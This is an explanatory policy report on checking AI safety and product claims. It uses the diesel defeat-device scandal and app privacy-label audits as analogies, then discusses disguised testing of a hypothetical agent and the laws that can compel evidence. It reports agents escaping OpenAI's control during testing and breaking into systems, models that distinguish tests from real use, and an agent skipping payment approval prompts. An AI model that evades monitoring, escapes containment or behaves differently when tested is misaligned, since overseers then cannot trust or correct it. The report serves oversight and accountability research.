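To sell a model in the United States, a carmaker must certify that the model meets emissions limits, and must test some cars again after production. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also tests cars in its own laboratory, but only a few dozen a year, according to a briefing for the US Congress, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015). In the European Union, national authorities approved each model after specialist firms had tested it. The manufacturer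 chose the firm, and most testing took place in the manufacturer's own laboratories. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) adds that the manufacturer could rehearse the test many times before the official run.

In the laboratory test, the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, which in the European version lasted 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres. A fixed, published test makes results easy to compare, but it also lets engineers write software that recognises it. According to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen's software recognised the test from signals including steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. Steering wheel position is useful because a car on rollers can reach motorway speed without anyone steering.

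When Volkswagen's software detected a test, it turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen eventually admitted that it had installed such a "defeat device" in 11 million cars worldwide.

### Three cars on the road

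The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned the tests that exposed the problem. It wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low NOx emissions, not to look for fraud, and it chose models sold in the United States. This account comes from the project timeline by CAFEE (2019), the engine research centre at West Virginia University that ran the tests. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the project's funding at about $69,387.

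Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) and drove them on five routes in California, through cities, on highways and in the hills. California's air regulator also tested two of the cars in its laboratory.

| Car | NOx on the road | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
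| A | 15–35 times the limit | Below the limit |
| B | 5–20 times the limit | Below the limit |
| C | At or below the limit on most routes, about 10 times the limit in the hills | Not tested |

The researchers also drove car B for almost 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. It averaged 0.26 grams of NOx per kilometre, about 16 times its laboratory result.

A broken part was an unlikely explanation because the same cars passed in one setting and failed in the other, and the researchers had checked for fault codes beforehand. A cold start normally raises NOx emissions, but the road tests began with warm engines, so cold engines could not explain the gap either. Car C, a BMW, showed that a diesel could stay within the limit in most conditions.

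The tests found a problem in two of the three cars, but three cars were too few to estimate how common it was. Thompson and colleagues explicitly limited their conclusions to the cars they had tested, and they could not tell from the exhaust why the results differed. Volkswagen at first blamed a software fault and said a voluntary recall would fix it. Its engineers admitted to the California regulator on 3 September 2015 that the cars had a defeat device, almost 16 months after the researchers had submitted their report. Neither Volkswagen's follow-up tests nor the EPA's had indicated a problem.

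### Tests that are harder to recognise

Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass an emissions test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory. The road test has urban, rural and motorway parts, and traffic makes every run different. To keep results comparable, the rules limit conditions such as temperature and allow for the lower accuracy of portable equipment. At first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, but this fell to 1.43 times and then, in September 2023, to 1.1. Manufacturers must also declare any software strategy that changes how the emissions controls work.

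Authorities now have to test cars already in use, which they select themselves. Each EU country must check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered, and test the exhaust emissions of a fifth of those. The European Court of Auditors calculated that the Netherlands would have to test the emissions of only three cars a year. The European Commission also runs its own tests and can fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. In September 2015, the US EPA warned manufacturers that it might add tests to look for defeat devices.

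The results in Europe are encouraging. *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers 117 cars tested on the road. About 90 were approved under the new rules, and all of these met the on-road NOx limits. Most of the older diesels exceeded the laboratory limits on the road, some by a very wide margin.

Those 90 clean results apply only under the test's conditions, which exclude temperatures below −7°C and aggressive driving. A manufacturer could still design a car to be clean only under those conditions. The European Court of Auditors warned of this risk and suggested testing cars outside them.

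Independent groups may also run tests, but a set of portable equipment costs around €80,000. Roadside sensors are cheaper and less accurate, but can usually identify a car whose emissions are far above the limit.

### App privacy labels against observed behaviour

Apple and Google require app developers to fill in a privacy label, which the stores display beside the app. The label lists the kinds of data the app collects and what happens to them. The developer is responsible for the label's accuracy, though users may easily assume that Apple or Google has confirmed it.

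*AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) tested 324 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. Apple provides no way to control the headset automatically, so the researchers built one device that imitates a Bluetooth mouse and keyboard and another that presses the headset's physical buttons. Their software explored each app for 20 minutes and recorded the data the app sent. They then compared this data with each app's privacy label, its privacy policy and a machine-readable declaration that developers submit to Apple.

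The researchers found at least one mismatch in 188 apps, or 58%. About 61% of the privacy-related data flows lacked proper disclosure. They saw 64 apps send a type of data that, according to the developer's label, the app did not collect. Apple reproduced the findings.

The researchers contacted 119 developers, and ten replied. One corrected its label, while others disputed how the researchers had classified the data. One of these thought "usage data" covered a device identifier, which Apple's definitions list separately. Some of the mismatches therefore depend on how one reads the categories.

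The largest comparable test on Android is an older study, *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024), which examined 4,986 popular free apps over a year. The researchers ran each app for five minutes on phones loaded with invented names and email addresses, then searched the outgoing traffic for those details. About 81% of the apps had at least one discrepancy with their label, as did 47 of the 99 Google-made apps the researchers could run.

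The 81% does not measure how often apps broke Google's rules, because the researchers counted data as collected whenever an app requested it from the phone's operating system, and Google's rules exempt data that never leaves the phone. By that broader definition, 69% of apps under-reported what they collected. The equivalent figure for sharing, 44%, is more reliable because it comes from network traffic, although Google exempts some of those transfers too.

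Studies that compare one document with another cover far more apps but provide weaker evidence. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites an analysis of over 100,000 apps available in both stores, which found that 60% had inconsistent labels. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) cites another, which found that privacy policies often described broader data collection than Apple's labels did. A mismatch shows that at least one statement is incomplete or that the two use different definitions. It does not show what the app does. *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, by Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, examined 1.1 million Android apps and found that developers over-reported as well as under-reported.

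Many wrong labels are probably honest mistakes. Arkalakis and colleagues found that 59% of the discrepancies came from third-party code in the apps. Four of the developers who replied to Xiong and colleagues had relied on what the suppliers of such code told them. Agent developers are often in the same position, because they may build on another company's model and tools without being able to inspect them.

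### What happens to data after it leaves the device

Researchers can see from an app's traffic what it sends and where, but not what the recipient does with it. Under Google's rules, a developer does not have to list data that its servers process only "ephemerally", meaning briefly and without keeping it. A researcher who sees a user's location leave the phone cannot tell whether the server discards it a second later or stores it for ten years. Arkalakis and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify what happens to data after it leaves the device.

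Researchers can learn even less from a browser agent's traffic, because the agent has to send its developer much of what the user sees to work. Comet, for instance, sends screenshots to Perplexity. Finding a customer's bank balance in Quillon's traffic would not contradict a promise to delete the balance or keep it out of training.

Whether a company has trained on customers' sessions with its agent is particularly hard to check from outside. A customer could invent a distinctive fact, mention it to the agent in many sessions, and later ask a new model about it from a different account. A correct answer would be strong evidence that the company had trained on the sessions. A wrong answer would mean little, because a model can memorise something without repeating it, even when somebody tries to make it do so. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain this in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency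 Policy*, and also point out that questioning a model can't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data.

None of the ten claims on the Quillon page covers how long the company keeps customers' data or whether it trains on that data. The table grades some typical claims on these subjects.

| Claim | What would settle it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The app on your computer sends nothing to advertising companies. | Recordings of the app's traffic, searched for one such transmission | 2 |
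| We never pass your data to advertising companies. | Records of what leaves the developer's servers, and its contracts | 3 |
| We delete browsing data after 30 days. | The developer's databases, backups and deletion records | 3 |
| We do not train models on customer data. | The complete training data and records of where it came from | 3 |
| We train only on data from customers who agreed. | Consent records, matched with the training data | 3 |

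Customers should treat the claim about training as grade 3 rather than grade 2, because the invented-fact test could in principle refute it but would miss too many violations. An auditor with access would still have to establish that the developer had handed over all the training data, the same difficulty as with an incomplete log. To check the deletion claim, the auditor could enter dummy records and look for them in the databases and backups after 30 days. A customer can only see that old sessions have disappeared from the account page. Customers who cannot accept that uncertainty have to keep the data to themselves, as the ARC Prize Foundation did when it declined to run its secret questions on Fable 5.

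Some companies avoid making a testable claim. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a study of AI companion apps, found that the policies of two apps, Linky and Nomi, allowed the use of data for "any purpose". An audit could not find a use of data that breaches such a policy. The policies also left it unclear whether the companies could train models on users' conversations.

### Unannounced tests of agents

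The road tests suggest a way to check claims about guardrails, costs and web conduct. Testers should use the version customers get, through an ordinary subscription that the developer cannot link to a testing organisation, and set tasks that look like a customer's errands rather than a public benchmark. A tester could set up a small online shop, send Quillon there to buy things, and check all three kinds of claim with the same purchases. The screen shows whether the agent asked before paying, the bill shows what the task cost, and the shop's server log shows how the agent identified itself.

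It also helps to repeat the comparison between laboratory and road by running one set of tasks that the developer or the agent could easily recognise as a test, and a similar set in disguise. Suppose the approval prompt appears in all 200 recognisable purchases but in only 180 of the 200 disguised ones. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Some models distinguish tests from real use, but the gap would not prove that Quillon had, because the disguised tasks may have been harder or the developer may have prepared for the recognisable ones.

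Diesel cars had a similar ambiguity. When several European authorities retested models from many manufacturers, almost all the recent diesels exceeded the NOx limit on the road, sometimes by a factor of more than ten. Defeat devices were only one of the reasons. Whatever the cause, the result of a disguised test matters most to a customer because it is closer to how the product behaves in use.

Unannounced tests can cost far less for agents than for cars, because testing an agent requires a subscription and some web pages rather than €80,000 of equipment. Like roadside sensors, cheap tests are best at detecting large violations.

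### Whether cars and apps are fair comparisons

A sceptic could object that both comparisons are misleading. Regulators measure cars in a fixed test against a limit in grams per kilometre, and a car stays much the same for years after it leaves the factory. An agent may change every week, and there is no agreed test or limit for most of what it does.

Volkswagen exploited the fixed test, so the point about fixed tests is weaker than it looks. European regulators improved the system by adding a test whose conditions vary within limits, with an allowance for measurement error. Testers of agents could do the same by drawing new tasks from a defined range and stating the margin of error. The lack of an agreed limit is a problem for a claim such as "blocks 99% of attacks", but much less of one for "always asks before it pays", because a single payment made without asking would disprove it.

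Products that change often can still be tested. Apps, like AI agents, change often, so Arkalakis and colleagues tested them repeatedly. Between March and June 2023, developers corrected the discrepancies in 81 apps and new ones appeared in 72 others, while the overall share of apps with discrepancies stayed at about 81%. A survey of many products can therefore remain informative for months after some of its individual results are out of date.

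A tester has to keep testing a single agent, with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Suppose a tester makes 30 purchases a week with Quillon, which would cost about $9 at the advertised price per task, plus the goods. If an update caused the agent to skip the approval prompt in 10% of purchases, that week's test would have a 96% chance of catching at least one skipped prompt (1 − 0.9³⁰). If the agent skipped it in only 1%, the chance would be 26%, and the company might replace the version before the tester noticed the problem.

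The objection is strongest when testers try to find out why a product failed. Volkswagen's software stayed in the cars, so regulators could keep examining the same models for more than a year until the company admitted what it had done. An agent's developer can replace a failed version overnight, and the old one may exist only on the developer's servers. Testers can record the date, the screen, the traffic and the bill, which is enough to show that the failure happened. To establish the cause, they would also need the developer to preserve the old version and let someone examine it.

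## Legal powers: when a company can be made to prove its claims

A developer that has replaced a faulty version of its agent may refuse to let anyone examine the old one. Outsiders then need the law, which can help in three ways. A state can punish false statements, a court or regulator can order a company to hand over evidence, and a law can require someone outside the company to assess it.

| Legal power | Claims on the Quillon page it can reach | Who sees the evidence |
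|---|---|---|
| Punishing false statements | All ten, under consumer law, if the false part would matter to a customer | Nobody, until someone investigates or sues |
| Ordering a company to produce evidence | Those that rest on company records, such as cost per task, the model used, the 99% figure, red-teaming and monitoring | The regulator or the opposing side, and the public if the evidence comes out in court |
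| Requiring outside assessment | Mainly red-teaming and monitoring, and only for the most powerful models | The assessor and sometimes a regulator; the public usually gets a summary |

A grade 3 claim (checkable with granted access) becomes a grade 4 claim (checkable under legal compulsion) when the developer refuses access and someone can legally override the refusal. Legal powers are much less useful for checking grade 5 claims (self-report only), because no company document can prove that a model has no hidden objectives.

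### SB 53 and statements about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly bans certain false safety claims. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, though most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

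Companies covered by the law may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The larger companies also may not misstate whether they follow their own framework. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, and the larger companies face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

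"Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Quillon's developer could therefore lie about approval prompts without breaching SB 53. SB 53 does not apply to the developer if it only rents Corvus 4 from another company.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, went further, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Seth and Sankarapu argue that SB 53 kept the claims about catastrophic risk but dropped the means of verifying them, including a third-party safety determination. They also say it dropped civil penalties, which is wrong, since SB 53 has them. But their main point holds, because a company can satisfy the law with its own documents, and independent evaluators do not routinely get the access needed to check what those documents say about catastrophic risk.

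SB 53 also protects employees who report a serious danger, but only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The law covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR. It would therefore give little protection to an employee who volunteered for a METR interview.

### Advertising law

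Consumer-protection law covers much more of the Quillon page. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's article, explains how the FTC applies this ban. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it.

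The reasonable-basis rule shifts much of the work of proving a claim to the company. To challenge claim 7, the FTC could ask Quillon for the tests behind the 99% figure and argue that they do not support it. The FTC would not have to find out what share of prompt-injection attacks Quillon blocks.

The FTC has used the rule against AI companies. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised that its tool detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC, the tool was 53% accurate on general text in independent testing. The agency also accused DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's. Both companies settled.

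The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. DoNotPay paid $193,000, and Workado paid nothing but had to keep evidence for its future claims. State penalties can be far larger because courts impose them for each violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties, at $1,250 per violation, against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

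Vague wording is safer for the company because courts tend to treat a phrase such as "industry-leading safety" as a boast that no reasonable buyer relies on. Brinsa points out that "sandboxed" or "monitored" could be either background description or a testable product claim, depending on where it appears. A promise of contained environments is more likely to count as a testable claim if it appears in a sales presentation to a business buyer.

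### Statements to investors

Securities law protects investors rather than customers, but a securities case can also examine whether a product works as claimed. In April 2025, US prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. He had raised more than $42 million for the app, which supposedly used AI to complete purchases on its own. Prosecutors allege that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors placed the orders by hand. Customers could not easily have discovered this, since their orders went through either way.

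The SEC had found a similar problem at Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice assistant for drive-through restaurants. Presto claimed that the product eliminated human order-taking, but most orders needed a person to step in. Presto settled in January 2025 without paying a penalty.

A stricter rule applies to Anthropic's share offering. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company was pitching the offering to investors on 26 October. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a materially false statement or left out a material fact when it took effect. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that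 they investigated carefully, but the company cannot. The legal protection for listed companies' forecasts does not cover initial public offerings.

Opinions can also create liability. In its 2015 *Omnicare* decision, the US Supreme Court held that investors may sue over a sincere opinion if the company left out facts about the basis for it and the omission made the opinion misleading. A company that wrote "we believe our monitoring is effective" while holding a report that found otherwise would run a considerable risk of liability.

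Section 11 covers only statements in the registration statement, so it would not reach a false claim in a system card unless the company repeated the claim in that filing. Investors could still sue over the system card under the general ban on securities fraud, but they would have to prove intent or recklessness. An evaluator who agreed to be named in the prospectus as the expert behind a safety claim could also be liable under Section 11, though AI evaluators do not normally take on that responsibility.

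### The FTC's demands for documents and testimony

Regulators also have powers to collect evidence, because a ban on false statements has little effect if nobody can find out what is true. On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and requested documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. The FTC can use the marketing and incident records to compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew at the time.

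The FTC confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*) that it was looking into possible consumer-protection violations, but it has not accused Anthropic or OpenAI of any. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It sent similar demands to people at other AI companies but did not identify them. Testimony can fill gaps in the documents, such as who read an alert and why they let a test continue.

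A company can ask the FTC to narrow one of these demands, and if the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to a federal court to enforce it. The agency must keep most of what it collects confidential. The FTC could therefore determine whether a company's monitoring claims were accurate without the public seeing the evidence, unless it brings a case or publishes a settlement.

### What the states allege against OpenAI

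On the day the FTC sent its demands, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports a more specific allegation, that OpenAI led people to believe ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. The suits are mostly about harm to children and vulnerable users, but the states also cite agents that broke into other companies' systems.

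OpenAI answered that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. All the allegations may predate the version for teenagers that the company introduced in August. The states say it is far from clear that this version is safer.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). It also wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

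California's suit, filed on 16 November, is the most relevant to claims about monitoring. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. The state alleges that these statements were misleading because OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

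California makes these allegations "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase for things a party believes but has yet to prove. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

California sued OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint's cover does not cite SB 53, although the unfair competition law also lets the state sue over breaches of other laws. The nuisance claim concerns the danger OpenAI allegedly created, so the state could pursue it even if OpenAI had never said anything publicly about monitoring.

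The investigation has already produced a figure outsiders did not have. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's public list had 19 incidents in mid-October. The two counts may use different definitions and cover different periods, but if they are comparable, OpenAI had publicly disclosed fewer than a quarter of the cases.

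But California obtained much less than it wanted. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, a little other public information, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents the company knew about. If the lawsuit goes ahead, the state can request internal emails and question staff under oath, and a judge can penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence, but this may take years.

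Evidence can disappear in the meantime, especially if a company keeps replacing its models. A coalition of attorneys general therefore wrote to OpenAI after the July attack, demanding that it preserve all relevant documents, data and communications. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the letter, which also called on OpenAI to protect employees who report harmful conduct. A company that destroys evidence after receiving such a letter risks penalties in a later case, even though the letter is not a court order.

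Even a successful lawsuit may not establish the facts. In August, Meta ended a trial over teenagers' use of social media by agreeing to an $18 billion settlement and new safety measures. A similar settlement could change how OpenAI tests its agents without a court deciding whether its earlier statements were true.

### The EU's outside evaluators

Lawsuits usually follow harm, but an assessment can take place before a product goes on sale. The European Union has the most developed rules for such assessments. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce any serious risks they find. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

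The Act does not require these companies to hire outside evaluators. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory must use qualified independent evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or it has searched properly and found nobody suitable. The company picks the evaluator. It sends its full report to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Companies that have not signed, such as Meta, must show compliance in some other way.

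Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. Companies can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information.

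The EU therefore has all three powers in one law, but they apply to models and serious risks, so an evaluator could spend months testing Corvus 4 without running Quillon. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

### New York, the White House and Congress

No US federal law requires routine outside assessment of AI models, and most US arrangements either let the company choose the assessor or assign the work to a government body.

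| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Who picks the assessor | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No private assessor required; a new state office reviews companies | The company's safety framework and the office's annual report |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | The company | The auditors report to the company's board |
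| Executive order of June 2026 | In force; voluntary for companies | The federal government does the vetting | As of September, the framework was confidential |
| Bills in Congress | Proposed | Mainly the federal government | Depends on the final text |

New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, will require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and false statements count as violations. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that could become a useful check if it has enough technical staff.

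The White House accord promises more outside scrutiny but has less legal force. Six AI companies signed it (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described several layers of oversight: internal risk reviews, then outside auditors and evaluators, whose reports the board of directors would review independently (The Hitavada, 2026, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*).

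A customer who never sees the auditor's report has to rely on the board. Desai recommends that reports state their scope, limits and material findings so that customers and regulators can judge them. The accord could still have legal consequences, because the FTC can investigate a company's advertised claim that it complies.

Newsday reports that the June 2026 executive order allows the government to spend up to a month before release examining advanced models for national security risks, if the developer agrees. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump in September to publish the framework for these reviews. Until the government publishes it, outsiders cannot tell what the government tested for when a model passes.

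Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the news site Transformer describes three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
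- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the system of resident bank examiners that Anthropic compared its METR arrangement to, because the company could not dismiss the evaluators. None of the three is law, and bills Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse.

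### Disclosure with liability, or routine audits

Lawmakers disagree about how much of this is necessary. SB 53 reflects the view that companies should publish what they do and face penalties if they lie. Disclosure costs less than auditing every company and does not require an agreed method for measuring AI risk, which Cotra doubts anyone has. It can also serve more readers than a single auditor's report. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that investors, governments, researchers and civil society groups need different information to make different decisions. They want companies to report regularly, in standard formats that allow comparison. Both have worked with Partnership on AI, which has drafted recommendations for such reports.

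Supporters of audits answer that readers of a polished, comparable report still can't tell whether it is true. Trahan has complained that "no independent auditors verify their safety claims" (quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*). A liability system depends on somebody discovering the lie, which often happens after the harm. The Hugging Face attack became public because an outside victim noticed it. Nobody has a reason to sue over weak monitoring that has not yet led to an incident.

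Whether a fine deters false claims depends on both its size and the chance of detection, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a company earns $5 million in extra sales from a false statement about its risk framework and has a 10% chance of getting caught. With SB 53's maximum of $1 million for one violation, the expected penalty is $100,000. If audits raised the chance of detection to 50%, the expected penalty would be $500,000, still a tenth of the gain. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, so even a 10% chance of detection gives an expected penalty of €30 million. The calculation leaves out lost customers and private lawsuits, which may cost the company more than the fine.

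Audits don't remove the need for liability, because an auditor needs the company to answer truthfully, and penalties for lying give it a strong reason to do so. Audits also help prosecutors, who have a much easier case with an audit report than with a blog post. The strongest objection to mandatory audits is practical. Desai warns that an assurance process too expensive for smaller developers would leave gaps in the market.

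The Center for Democracy and Technology lists several proposals for oversight: audits of particular uses, private bodies that certify models against specific claims, a single independent testing organisation, government approval before release, and evaluators embedded in companies. For Quillon, a body that certified specific claims would be more useful than one that tested models for catastrophic risk, because it could test whether the agent asks before it pays.

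### Whether liability makes companies say less

If false safety claims lead to lawsuits, a cautious lawyer may advise a company to make fewer safety claims. California's deception case relies on OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring. A competitor that had made no such assurances would be harder to sue for deception, even if its monitoring was worse.

Research on company accounts gives some support to this worry. In 1995 Congress made it harder to sue listed companies over forecasts. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that high-technology firms then issued more forecasts. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) found that companies tended to provide less information after shareholders sued them over their disclosures.

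Liability can also encourage companies to disclose bad news. Skinner (1994) found that companies gave early warning of about 25% of large negative earnings surprises, compared with less than 10% of other results, probably partly because shareholders can sue a company for withholding bad news. Consistent with this, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus about government scrutiny that it had little commercial reason to publicize. But a prospectus is a special case, because omitting a material risk can create as much liability as misstating one.

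These studies concern financial information, and there is little direct evidence on AI companies. Average transparency scores fell between 2024 and 2025, before SB 53 took effect and before the lawsuits of 2026, so the fall cannot be a response to either. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's November assessment to protect information from competitors, and did not cite the risk of lawsuits.

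A law can reduce companies' incentive to stay silent by requiring them to publish, as SB 53 does for risk frameworks, and by protecting honest mistakes, as SB 53's good-faith exemption does. It is much harder to stop them from becoming vague. A developer could meet a duty to describe its monitoring with a sentence like claim 9. To prevent this, regulators would have to specify the figures they want, such as coverage and response time.

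Liability may also affect which evaluators companies let in. Brinsa reports that the FTC plans to request information from METR, and an evaluator's notes could become evidence against the company that admitted it. A developer that can refuse an assessment might then decide it is safest to let evaluators see very little. Compulsory assessment would remove that choice, but companies might still become less willing to share more than the law requires.
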